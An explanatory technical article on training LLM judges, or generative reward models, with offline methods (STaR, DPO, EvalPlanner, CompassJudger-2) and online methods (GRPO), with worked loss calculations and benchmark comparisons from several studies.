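# Training Generative Reward Models with Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning, and What It Costs

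## What a generative reward model is and how reinforcement learning applies to it

A generative reward model is a language model that assesses answers in writing. It takes a question and one or more answers, writes out its reasoning, called the trace, and then gives a verdict ("Answer 1 is better") or a score ("7 out of 10"). Researchers usually call it a judge. Developers use judges mainly to supply the reward when they train another language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. They also use judges to pick the best of several finished answers and to filter training data.

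In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable. This requires a way to score answers, but nobody has to write example answers.

For some tasks, a short program can produce the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checkers such as unit tests for code and comparison with the known result in mathematics. These checkers are precise, but they work only where a reference solution exists, and most return only pass or fail. An essay or advice to a worried patient has no reference solution. People could score such answers by hand, but a training run produces far more of them than people can read. So developers collect a limited number of preferences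 and train a reward model to extend them to answers that nobody has rated. The preferences come from human annotators or, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes, increasingly from other language models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The stock usually consists of comparisons: a question, two answers, and a note of which one the annotator preferred. The standard way to get scores out of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose that each answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of an annotator preferring Answer 1 is its share of the combined strength:

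P(1 preferred to 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eˢ, and divide top and bottom by the exponential of the first score. The result depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), about 0.73, as do scores of 102 and 101. A single score from such a model therefore means little without another to compare it to.

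A scalar reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over all the comparisons. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises its score relative to the rejected answer's. The trained model scores each answer in a single pass, without generating text.

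### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative judges

Take the question "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?" Answer 1 is "Because the air pressure is lower there." Answer 2 is "Because the air is colder there." (The scores and critiques that follow are invented.)

A scalar model might output 2.3 for Answer 1 and −0.4 for Answer 2, without giving reasons for the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap of 2.7 into a predicted 94% chance that an annotator prefers Answer 1.

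A semi-scalar model first writes a critique, such as "Answer 2 mentions the cold, which does not set the boiling point", and a numerical layer then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique. In some versions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to a particular word, such as "Yes" when it is asked whether an answer is correct. The terminology is unsettled, and Liu, Xu and colleagues classify this hybrid as a generative model, under the name "generative RMs with scalar outputs".

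A fully generative judge writes its score as part of the text. It ends its critique with, for example, "Answer 1: 9. Answer 2: 3", and a short program extracts the numbers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses S for a numerical score and C for a critique. The reward is S in a scalar model, the pair (S, C) in a semi-scalar model and C alone in a generative model.

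A scalar model returns the same number every time it scores the same answer, whereas a generative judge produces different traces and sometimes different verdicts, which a developer can combine by voting. Semi-scalar models gain less from repeated sampling. When Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled one eight times, its critiques varied a great deal but its numbers hardly did, and average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for their own generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Reinforcement learning also depends on variation between samples, because it works by comparing different outputs for the same input.

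A judge can work pairwise or pointwise, whatever the form of its output. A pairwise judge selects the better of two answers. A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score, so it can also judge a single answer. The pointwise judge that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained takes all the candidate answers at once and writes a score from 1 to 10 for each, while the one in *IRPM* (2026) takes one answer at a time.

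Researchers disagree about which type of reward model is most accurate. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that generative models generally do better, though they cost more to run and are harder to train. Lambert writes that they tend to score below existing reward models on benchmarks. A matched comparison by Liu, Wang and colleagues suggests how both could be right. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative judge from the same 27-billion-parameter base model, Gemma-2, with training data as similar as the two designs allowed. Averaged over four benchmark scores, the generative judge came out slightly ahead, 69.9 to 68.6, but there were larger gaps in both directions on individual benchmarks. The Bradley-Terry model led 66.7 to 59.8 on answers that can be checked for correctness, while the generative judge led 69.0 to 57.9 on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. These results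 come from only one base model, which is now old, but they are evidence against ranking any type as most accurate across all tasks.

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues prompted off-the-shelf language models to compare chatbot answers, a practice now known as LLM-as-a-judge. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers then began to train judges, at first by supervised learning on example judgments and by direct preference optimization. From 2025 they also used reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable verdicts, after that method had worked for mathematical reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) sorts the field into prompted judges, scalar models and generative reward models. Its examples of generative reward models, including RM-R1, JudgeLRM and J1, are models trained specifically to judge.

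### Judging as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning needs a situation, an action and a reward. For a language model, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and each action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the only reward arrives after the last token, the sum of rewards is that final reward, and one can treat the whole text as a single action.

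When reinforcement learning is applied to judging, the input q is a question with its answers, and the action z is the trace plus the verdict. The reward comes from comparing the verdict with a label, which is the known correct verdict. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives a similar description. *J1* (2025) sets the reward to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is the judge's accuracy.

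The recasting works because even when a question is open-ended, judging the responses to it has a right answer for training purposes. A one-line program can check whether the judge picked the essay that the annotators picked, although no program can check whether an essay is good. Supervised training would need example reasoning traces, which preference datasets rarely contain. Reinforcement learning needs only the label and leaves the judge to find traces that lead to it. However, a pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

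Pointwise judges need one more step, because a comparison label does not specify the correct score for an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a reward of +1 if the answer labelled best scores higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. In *IRPM*, the judge writes several scores for the preferred answer and several for the rejected one, and each score is rewarded based on how it compares with the other answer's scores.

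### Two training loops

Reinforcement learning refers to two processes here, which readers of the literature often confuse. The judge-training loop updates the judge, while the policy-training loop keeps the judge's weights fixed and uses its verdicts to update a different model.

| | Judge-training loop | Policy-training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose weights change | the judge | the policy |
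| Input | a question with its answers | a question |
| Output | a trace and a verdict | an answer |
| Where the reward comes from | agreement with a stored label | the judge's verdict or score |

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means whichever model is being trained, so papers on training judges often call the judge the policy. Reserving the word for the model that writes the answers is less confusing.

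For the mountain question, one step of the judge-training loop starts with both answers and the label "Answer 1". The judge writes several judgments, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the loop updates the judge's weights. In the policy-training loop, the policy gets only the question. It writes several new answers, the judge scores them, and the loop updates the policy's weights. These new answers have no labels, so if the judge scores one wrongly, nothing in the loop corrects the error and the policy learns from it.

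### Offline, iterative and online training

Both loops alternate between sampling texts and updating weights, and the terms offline and online describe how often training switches between the two. In offline training, a developer samples and stores all the judgments before training on them. Iterative training repeats this for a few rounds, sampling from the newly improved model each time. In online training, the current model writes new judgments for every update.

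*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats offline and online training as settings of one parameter, the number of updates s that pass before the sampling model receives the latest weights. At s = 1, training is fully online. Larger values give what the paper calls semi-online training, and still larger values give the iterative and offline regimes. Stored data is convenient because sampling and training can run at different times and on different machines. But as the judge improves, the mistakes in the stored traces become less representative of the ones it still makes. Pan and colleagues note this limit for any method with fixed preference pairs.

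The two most common algorithms for training judges are direct preference optimization (DPO), which can learn from stored samples, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which requires samples from the current model.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a pair of texts for the same input and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. For a judge, both texts are judgments of the same comparison. The chosen one, z⁺, ends in the right verdict, and the rejected one, z⁻, in the wrong one. The loss for one pair is

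L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(z⁺|q) / π₀(z⁺|q) ) − log( π(z⁻|q) / π₀(z⁻|q) ) ] )

Here π(z|q) is the probability that the judge under training writes judgment z for input q. π₀(z|q) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the judge from before training. β is a positive constant that the developer sets, and σ is again the logistic function. The expression is the Bradley-Terry loss with the scalar model's score replaced by β times the logarithm of π(z|q)/π₀(z|q), the ratio of the judgment's current probability to its probability before training. For this reason, surveys list DPO as an "implicit" reward model.

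At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that after some training the log-ratio is +3 for the chosen judgment and −5 for the rejected one. The difference is 8, and multiplying it by β gives 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the loss is now −log 0.69, or 0.37. Log-ratios of −2 and −10 would give the same loss, because their difference is also 8. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the chosen judgment less probable, as long as the rejected judgment's probability falls by a larger factor.

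### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO dispenses with pairs. For each input the current judge writes a group of judgments, or rollouts, each rollout receives its reward, and the algorithm compares every reward with the rest of the group. The comparison yields the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than average a rollout was:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In this formula, rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average.

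In a group of 8 rollouts on the mountain question, 6 might pick Answer 1 (reward 1) and 2 might pick Answer 2 (reward 0). The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The advantages sum to zero, so each wrong rollout, being rarer, has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as each correct one. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, it would get +2.65 and each wrong rollout would get −0.38. Liu, Wang and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages as 1 and 0 because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in offset or scale.

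The advantage then multiplies the update. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, explains, the basic step has two factors: the direction in which to move the weights so that a text becomes more probable, and a number for how good the text was. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, trace and verdict alike, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO adds two brakes. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

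J = average over rollouts i and tokens t of min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL(π, π₀)

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t in rollout i, divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. The objective averages first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a successful rollout has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

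The other restraint is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀), measures how far the judge's output probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen reference model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, much as β in DPO controls how closely the trained model stays to its reference. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. When the penalty was too small, their judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards other domains. The strong penalty also kept the judgments in the required format, so they used no separate reward for formatting.

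### Groups that produce no signal

Suppose all 8 rollouts pick the right answer. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all the advantages are 0. Eight wrong rollouts give the same result. The group uses as much compute as any other, but it doesn't change the judge except through the KL penalty.

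Such groups are common once a judge is good. If it is right 75% of the time on a given comparison, about one in ten groups of 8 will be uniform. At 95%, about two in three will be. Smaller groups are uniform more often. With 4 rollouts, which Liu, Wang and colleagues chose as a compromise between efficiency and performance, a 75% success rate already makes about a third of the groups uniform. They reduced the problem in advance by dropping every comparison that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, had judged correctly all three times it tried.

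The same arithmetic applies in the policy-training loop, with the judge's scores in place of the labels. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that return true or false with judges that return a rating from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied answers in all eight settings and fewer groups with identical scores in seven of them, but a finer scale breaks ties whether or not the judge can tell the answers apart. Policies trained on ratings also did better on average, though only in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. They did better in seven of the eight comparisons that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and in three of the other eight.

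## Offline training: labelled comparisons and the judge's own reasoning

A developer who trains a judge offline needs labelled comparisons and traces. Since preference datasets rarely include traces, a language model has to write them, usually the judge itself. The labels then separate the traces that reached the right verdict from those that did not. (Meta-Rewarding, a method from 2024, manages without labels by having the model judge its own judgments.)

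### Human labels and synthetic pairs

HelpSteer2 is a typical human-annotated dataset, with about 10,000 annotations. Annotators gave each answer separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) turned these scores into labels by adding them up with weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4, in that order, so verbosity counts against an answer. UltraFeedback is larger, with 61,000 comparisons of answers to general instructions, but an AI model supplied its ratings.

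Human labels are expensive, particularly for code and mathematics, where the annotators have to be experts. They also become outdated, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the annotated answers come from older models, while the judge will have to assess newer ones. A synthetic pair needs no annotator, because the developer generates the two answers in a way that should make one of them worse.

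The best-known synthetic set for training judges has about 22,000 pairs. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) built it for *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* to train a judge called EvalPlanner, and *J1* reused it. It has 17,588 pairs based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 4,141 based on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. A Mixtral model wrote the answers in all the pairs.

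The WildChat pairs use a construction that Wang and colleagues devised. Mixtral first answers the user's instruction normally, and this becomes the chosen answer. It then writes a distorted instruction, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected one. For example (the texts are invented):

- **Original instruction:** Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?
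- **Chosen answer:** The air pressure is lower there, so the water needs less heat before its vapour can push back the air and form bubbles.
- **Distorted instruction:** At what temperature does water boil on a high mountain?
- **Rejected answer:** At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, and the boiling point falls further as you climb.

The judge sees only the original instruction and the two answers. The rejected answer was written for a distorted version of that instruction. It is fluent, accurate and on the subject, so the judge has to check it against the original instruction to reject it. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer. After one round of training on those answers, the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning, compared with about 84% with distorted instructions.

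For the MATH pairs, Mixtral writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program compares their final results with the known one. In a geometry problem that Saha and colleagues use as an illustration, triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle, AB is a diameter, the angle at A is 14°, and the task is to find the angle at B. One solution might use the fact that the angle opposite a diameter is always 90° to get 180 − 90 − 14 = 76°. This matches the known result, so the solution is a chosen answer. A solution based on the mistaken assumption that the two remaining angles are equal would give (180 − 14)/2 = 83° and be a rejected answer.

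Neither method guarantees a correct label. Comparing final results accepts a solution that reaches 76° by faulty reasoning. The distorted instruction sometimes produces an answer that also suits the original one, as seems to happen in a training example that Wang and colleagues print. The user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers compute 35% with the same formula in nearly the same words. In the trace, the judge nevertheless picks the first answer on the ground that "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation", so a judge trained on this trace learns to look for a phrase.

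Synthetic pairs worked about as well as human-labelled ones. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on each kind with the same procedure, in several rounds. After the first round, the judge trained on human labels scored higher on RewardBench, 85.6% to 83.9%. By the third, the judge trained on synthetic pairs was slightly ahead, 87.5% to 87.0%. It reached 88.3% in the fifth round, while the run on human labels ended at 87.0% in its fourth. In the fourth round, the judge trained on synthetic pairs was better on difficult chat comparisons (80.3% to 77.2%), and the one trained on human labels was better on reasoning (85.1% to 82.2%). Mixing the two kinds made little difference. The best mixtures scored 85.8% after one round, and accuracy varied with the proportions in no clear pattern. A scalar model built from the same Llama model and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, slightly above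 all of these judges.

The subject of the training questions also affects which comparisons a judge handles well. Saha and colleagues trained one judge on 2,500 MATH questions and another on 2,500 from WildChat. On RewardBench, the MATH judge scored higher on reasoning (93.4% to 89.3%), while the WildChat judge scored higher on difficult chat (82.9% to 79.8%). A developer who needs a general judge therefore has reason to train on both kinds of question.

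### Learning from sampled traces

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, which trains a model on those of its own reasoning traces that led to correct answers. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the idea to judging. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the labelled comparisons into three equal parts, one per round.
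2. Let the current judge write traces and verdicts for the comparisons in this round's part.
3. Check each verdict against the label.
4. Train the judge on the result, and start the next round with the updated judge.

They tried two ways of doing step 4. STaR-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning) keeps only the judgments with the right verdict and makes them more probable. STaR-DPO pairs right judgments with wrong ones and applies the DPO loss given earlier. For a right judgment z⁺ of a comparison q, the STaR-SFT loss is

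L = −log π(z⁺|q)

Both losses cover the reasoning trace as well as the verdict. STaR-SFT is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a right judgment earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the judge is right in six of eight attempts at a comparison, STaR-SFT discards the two wrong judgments and trains on the other six, so it mostly reinforces what the judge already does. STaR-DPO also uses the wrong judgments, but it needs at least one right and one wrong judgment per comparison, so it can't use comparisons that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong.

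Mahan and colleagues set β to 1, which is high. With log-ratios of +3 and −5, the loss was 0.37 at β = 0.1 but is 0.0003 at β = 1. The training signal therefore nearly vanishes long before the judge has moved that far from its starting point.

They ran the experiment once on UltraFeedback and once on UltraInteract, a set of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. Each time they tested the judges on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which none of the judges had trained on. As baselines, they trained a Bradley-Terry scalar model and a version of the judge that outputs its verdict without a trace. For the judges that write traces, they sampled 32 judgments per comparison and took the majority verdict.

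| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with traces | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | – |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Trained without traces | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Bradley-Terry scalar | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |

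On UltraFeedback, STaR-SFT did not improve the judge's accuracy, while STaR-DPO raised it to the level of the scalar model. On UltraInteract, the scalar model and the judge without traces scored about 94% on the kind of data they were trained on, ahead of STaR-DPO at 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning comparisons, however, both fell below the untrained judge, and the scalar model did worse than chance, while STaR-DPO reached 87.2%. STaR-DPO slightly reduced the judge's accuracy on the rest of RewardBench, from 78.0% to 75.0%.

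Voting accounts for a good part of this. With a single judgment per comparison, the STaR-DPO judge trained on UltraFeedback scored 72.1% on held-out comparisons and 79.2% on RewardBench, about the same as the 78.9% scored by the judge that writes no trace. The STaR-DPO judge's lead on RewardBench came from voting over 32 sampled traces. Mahan and colleagues don't report single-judgment scores for the reasoning comparisons, where the gap was much larger.

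These results are from 2024 and cover one small model, but the contrast between the two losses has held up. Saha and colleagues found it again a few months later with a model nine times the size. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model started at 84.0% on RewardBench and reached 86.2% after they trained it on 2,500 MATH questions to output verdicts alone. Training it to imitate correct traces instead was hardly better, at 86.8%, but following that with DPO raised the score to 90.5%.

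### Traces from other sources

Sampling produces no correct trace for a comparison if the judge never reaches the right verdict on it. In STaR's original remedy, the developer tells a model which answer is better and asks it to explain why, so every comparison gets a trace with the right verdict. Another remedy is to use traces from a stronger model.

Mahan and colleagues tried both on UltraFeedback, with three rounds of supervised training. The first round used traces borrowed from GPT-4 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the later rounds used traces the judge wrote itself. Each cell gives accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, then on RewardBench.

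| Source of traces | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge itself | 68.6 / 77.3 | 67.7 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, then the judge | 70.5 / 77.1 | 70.1 / 68.8 | 69.6 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4, then the judge | 62.9 / 69.6 | 68.6 / 75.6 | 71.7 / 78.3 |
| Written backwards from the label | 73.1 / 75.8 | 73.6 / 71.9 | 73.2 / 69.5 |

Training on the backward traces matched STaR-DPO on held-out comparisons, but accuracy on RewardBench fell with every round. The split was wider on UltraInteract, where held-out accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.8% over the three rounds while RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.2%, a decline that testing only on held-out comparisons would have missed.

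Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the training traces and the judge's own writing. The judge learns to reproduce the traces' reasoning on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it writes reasoning unlike any it trained on. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, cite the same mismatch as their reason for avoiding teacher models altogether.

Another weakness of backward traces is that a model that already knows the verdict can write a justification without finding the evidence, and the judge won't be given the verdict in use. Work on mathematical reasoning describes the same problem. *HEAL* (2026) raises as a central concern that traces written with the answer in view may be consistent with it without being valid. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) calls such steps rationalization shortcuts. It reports that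 supervised training, which imitates every token equally, leads models to memorize these shortcuts and then generalize poorly when no solution is available. The learning rate may also explain part of the damage in the judging experiment. It was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the backward traces, twenty times the rate for STaR-SFT, so the weights may have changed more.

The results with traces from other models fit the mismatch theory less well. GPT-4's traces did hurt at first, and training only on them gave a similarly poor 62.6% and 70.5%. But after two more rounds on its own traces, the judge that had started with GPT-4's finished above the one that had used its own throughout. Traces from the larger Llama did no harm in the first round, but RewardBench accuracy collapsed in the second and third, when the judge was already training on its own traces. If using another model's traces were the whole problem,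 those later rounds should have helped.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they held the answers fixed and changed only the model that judged them. Llama-3-70B reached 83.9% on RewardBench after one round of training on Mixtral's traces, compared with 80.0% after one round on its own. So a developer can reasonably start from another model's traces, provided that the other model had to find the verdict for itself and the developer tests the judge on unfamiliar comparisons. The case against backward traces is stronger, though it rests mainly on this one set of experiments.

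*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger teacher model to score traces that the judge writes, rather than training the judge on the teacher's writing. For each token, the training signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the judge's. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the judge does, training raises the judge's probability for it, and otherwise lowers it. Su and colleagues used separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, and could show a teacher evaluation criteria that the judge did not see. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their judges scored 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than judges trained by GRPO on a mix of the three subjects. The method is not offline, because it samples new traces throughout training.

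### Self-Taught Evaluators: repeating the loop

Wang and colleagues ran the sample-and-filter loop for five rounds on the distorted-instruction pairs, using a much larger model than Mahan and colleagues had used. They selected 20,582 WildChat instructions that called for reasoning. For each pair, the current judge wrote 15 judgments, and they kept one correct judgment at random or dropped the pair if none was correct. They balanced the set so that the first and second answers won equally often, since a judge can otherwise learn to favour a position. Each round began again from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so only the traces improved from one round to the next.

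Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% in the first round and reached 88.3% in the fifth. The first round used Mixtral's traces, and the later rounds, which brought smaller gains, used the judge's own. Most of the improvement was in difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning rose only 2.5 points, even though the training instructions came from that category.

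As the judge improves, it finds a correct trace for more pairs, so later rounds of the loop include harder ones. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) measured this in a similar loop, where an 11-billion-parameter model judges answers about images. The share of usable pairs rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

However, sampling 15 times is a lenient filter. If the judge reaches the labelled verdict in only 10% of its attempts at a pair, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts reaches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The resulting trace is good if the pair is hard but correctly labelled, and bad if the label is wrong, as it arguably is for the two 35% answers. The loop trains on the trace in both cases. A developer could require several attempts to match the label before keeping a pair, which would remove most bad labels but also many of the hard pairs.

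Gains on other tests were smaller than the 13-point gain. On HelpSteer2's validation comparisons, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and position-consistent accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. On MT-Bench, agreement with human preferences went from 77.8% to 78.9%, with no steady trend between rounds. The judge also remained sensitive to the order of the answers, scoring 91.1% on RewardBench when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first.

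### EvalPlanner: a plan, its execution and two rounds of DPO

In the traces so far, the judge decides what to look for while reading the answers. In EvalPlanner, a method from Saha and colleagues, the judge first writes a plan for assessing answers to the instruction, without seeing any of them. For the triangle problem, the plan contains a worked solution, 76°, and a list of what to check. The judge then reads both answers, carries out the plan step by step and gives its verdict.

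For each comparison, the judge writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order, for a total of 40 judgments. Each DPO pair combines one right and one wrong execution of the same plan with the answers in the same order. A set of four executions yields four pairs if two are right, three if three are right, and none if all four are right.

Training has three stages. The first is supervised training on one correct judgment for each of 5,000 comparisons, half from WildChat and half from MATH, mainly to teach the judge the format. The second is DPO on the same 5,000 comparisons. In the third, the updated judge generates new plans and executions for the remaining 17,000 or so comparisons, and a second round of DPO trains it on these outputs.

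A second round of DPO improved the judge more than extra comparisons did. One round on 5,000 pairs brought its RewardBench score to 92.3%, and one round on all 22,000 brought it to 92.5%. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs over two rounds brought it to 93.9%. This is probably because the judge stops making some of the mistakes stored in its training data as it improves, and the second round replaced them with newer ones.

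What DPO teaches about planning is less clear. Saha and colleagues present the method as improving plans and executions together. Consider the loss for one pair, though, and write p for the shared plan and e⁺ and e⁻ for the two executions with their verdicts. The log-ratio of the chosen judgment splits into two parts:

log( π(p|q) / π₀(p|q) ) + log( π(e⁺|q,p) / π₀(e⁺|q,p) )

The chosen and rejected judgments share the same plan, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two judgments, so the plan's part cancels. Such a pair can teach the judge to carry out a plan better, but it doesn't directly train the judge to write a better plan. For that, a developer would have to pair a judgment that follows a good plan with one that follows a poor plan. Plans can still change in the supervised stage, or as a side effect of training on these pairs, because the same weights produce both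 plans and executions.

The form of the plan affected accuracy. After supervised training alone, judges with free-form plans scored 86.8%, against 84.8% when the plan had to be a list of verification questions and 83.9% when it had to be a list of criteria. Sampling five plans with eight executions each, instead of three plans with four, raised accuracy after DPO from 88.8% to 90.5%.

Trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, EvalPlanner scored slightly higher on RewardBench than judges trained on 80,000 and 680,000 pairs. Its results were more modest on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions. Training raised position-consistent accuracy from 50.3% to 50.9% for the version built on Llama 3.1, and from 48.6% to 56.6% for the one built on Llama 3.3. *J1* later trained online on the same pairs and scored higher on most benchmarks.

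### CompassJudger-2: extra weight on the verdict

A judge's reasoning trace may be several hundred tokens long, and the verdict is often only one of them. Supervised training gives that token the same weight as any other. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate loss for the verdict token.

Zhang and colleagues generated their traces with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had to set out what the user wanted, list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, reason from these and then choose the better answer. For comparisons that had labels but no written judgments, they sampled eight candidate judgments and kept those that agreed with the label. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the traces, rewritten public judgments and ordinary instruction data. The instruction data preserved the models' general abilities and had little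 effect on judging.

The loss for the verdict starts from the policy gradient, which is the basic reinforcement-learning update described earlier. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward depends only on the verdict token, and so keep only that token's term:

L = −log π(right verdict | q, trace)

They average this over the sampled traces and add a supervised loss on the traces. Despite its name, the procedure is much closer to supervised training than to GRPO. A full policy gradient uses samples from the model being trained and also raises the probability of the reasoning that led to a correct verdict. Here the traces are fixed and come from another model, so the averaged term only teaches the judge to draw the right conclusion from a given trace.

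Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of the verdict loss. The most successful was a margin loss:

L = max( 0, γ − log π(right verdict) + log π(wrong verdict) ), with γ = 10

If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the ordinary loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, which pushes the judge only slightly. The margin loss is 10 − 2.2 = 7.8, and it reaches zero only when the right verdict is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the wrong one. This pushes the judge towards near-certainty on every comparison, which may be a drawback for anyone who wants to use the verdict's probability as a measure of confidence.

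The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks without any verdict loss and 72.1 with the margin loss. The other two versions of the loss, one modelled on DPO and one that rescales the probabilities, made practically no difference, averaging 69.5 and 70.0. About two thirds of the margin loss's gain came from one benchmark, RMB, and it added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on each of the other three. The untrained 7-billion model averaged 57.3, so most of the improvement came from the training data, including the filtered traces, rather than from the loss. The 32-billion model improved less, from 70.9 to 73.3.

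### Filtered traces at a larger scale

Xu and colleagues used the simplest of these methods, supervised training on the judge's own correct traces, and focused their effort on the data, a set of 2.5 million examples. Besides pairwise comparisons, the set covers single ratings, checking answers with and without a reference solution, and finding the faulty step in a solution. They criticize the distorted-instruction approach because it produces only pairs and takes all its answers from one fixed model. Their own set includes answers from twelve models in six families.

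The judge works through this set in batches, writing four judgments for each example. Training uses one correct judgment, chosen at random, and drops the example if none is correct. Each new batch continues from the updated weights, whereas Wang and colleagues restarted from the original model every round. Xu and colleagues chose this method over reinforcement learning because it is stable and needs less computing per update. Their experience is hard to reconcile with the flat STaR-SFT result on UltraFeedback. The studies differ in model, amount and variety of data, and label quality, and no experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

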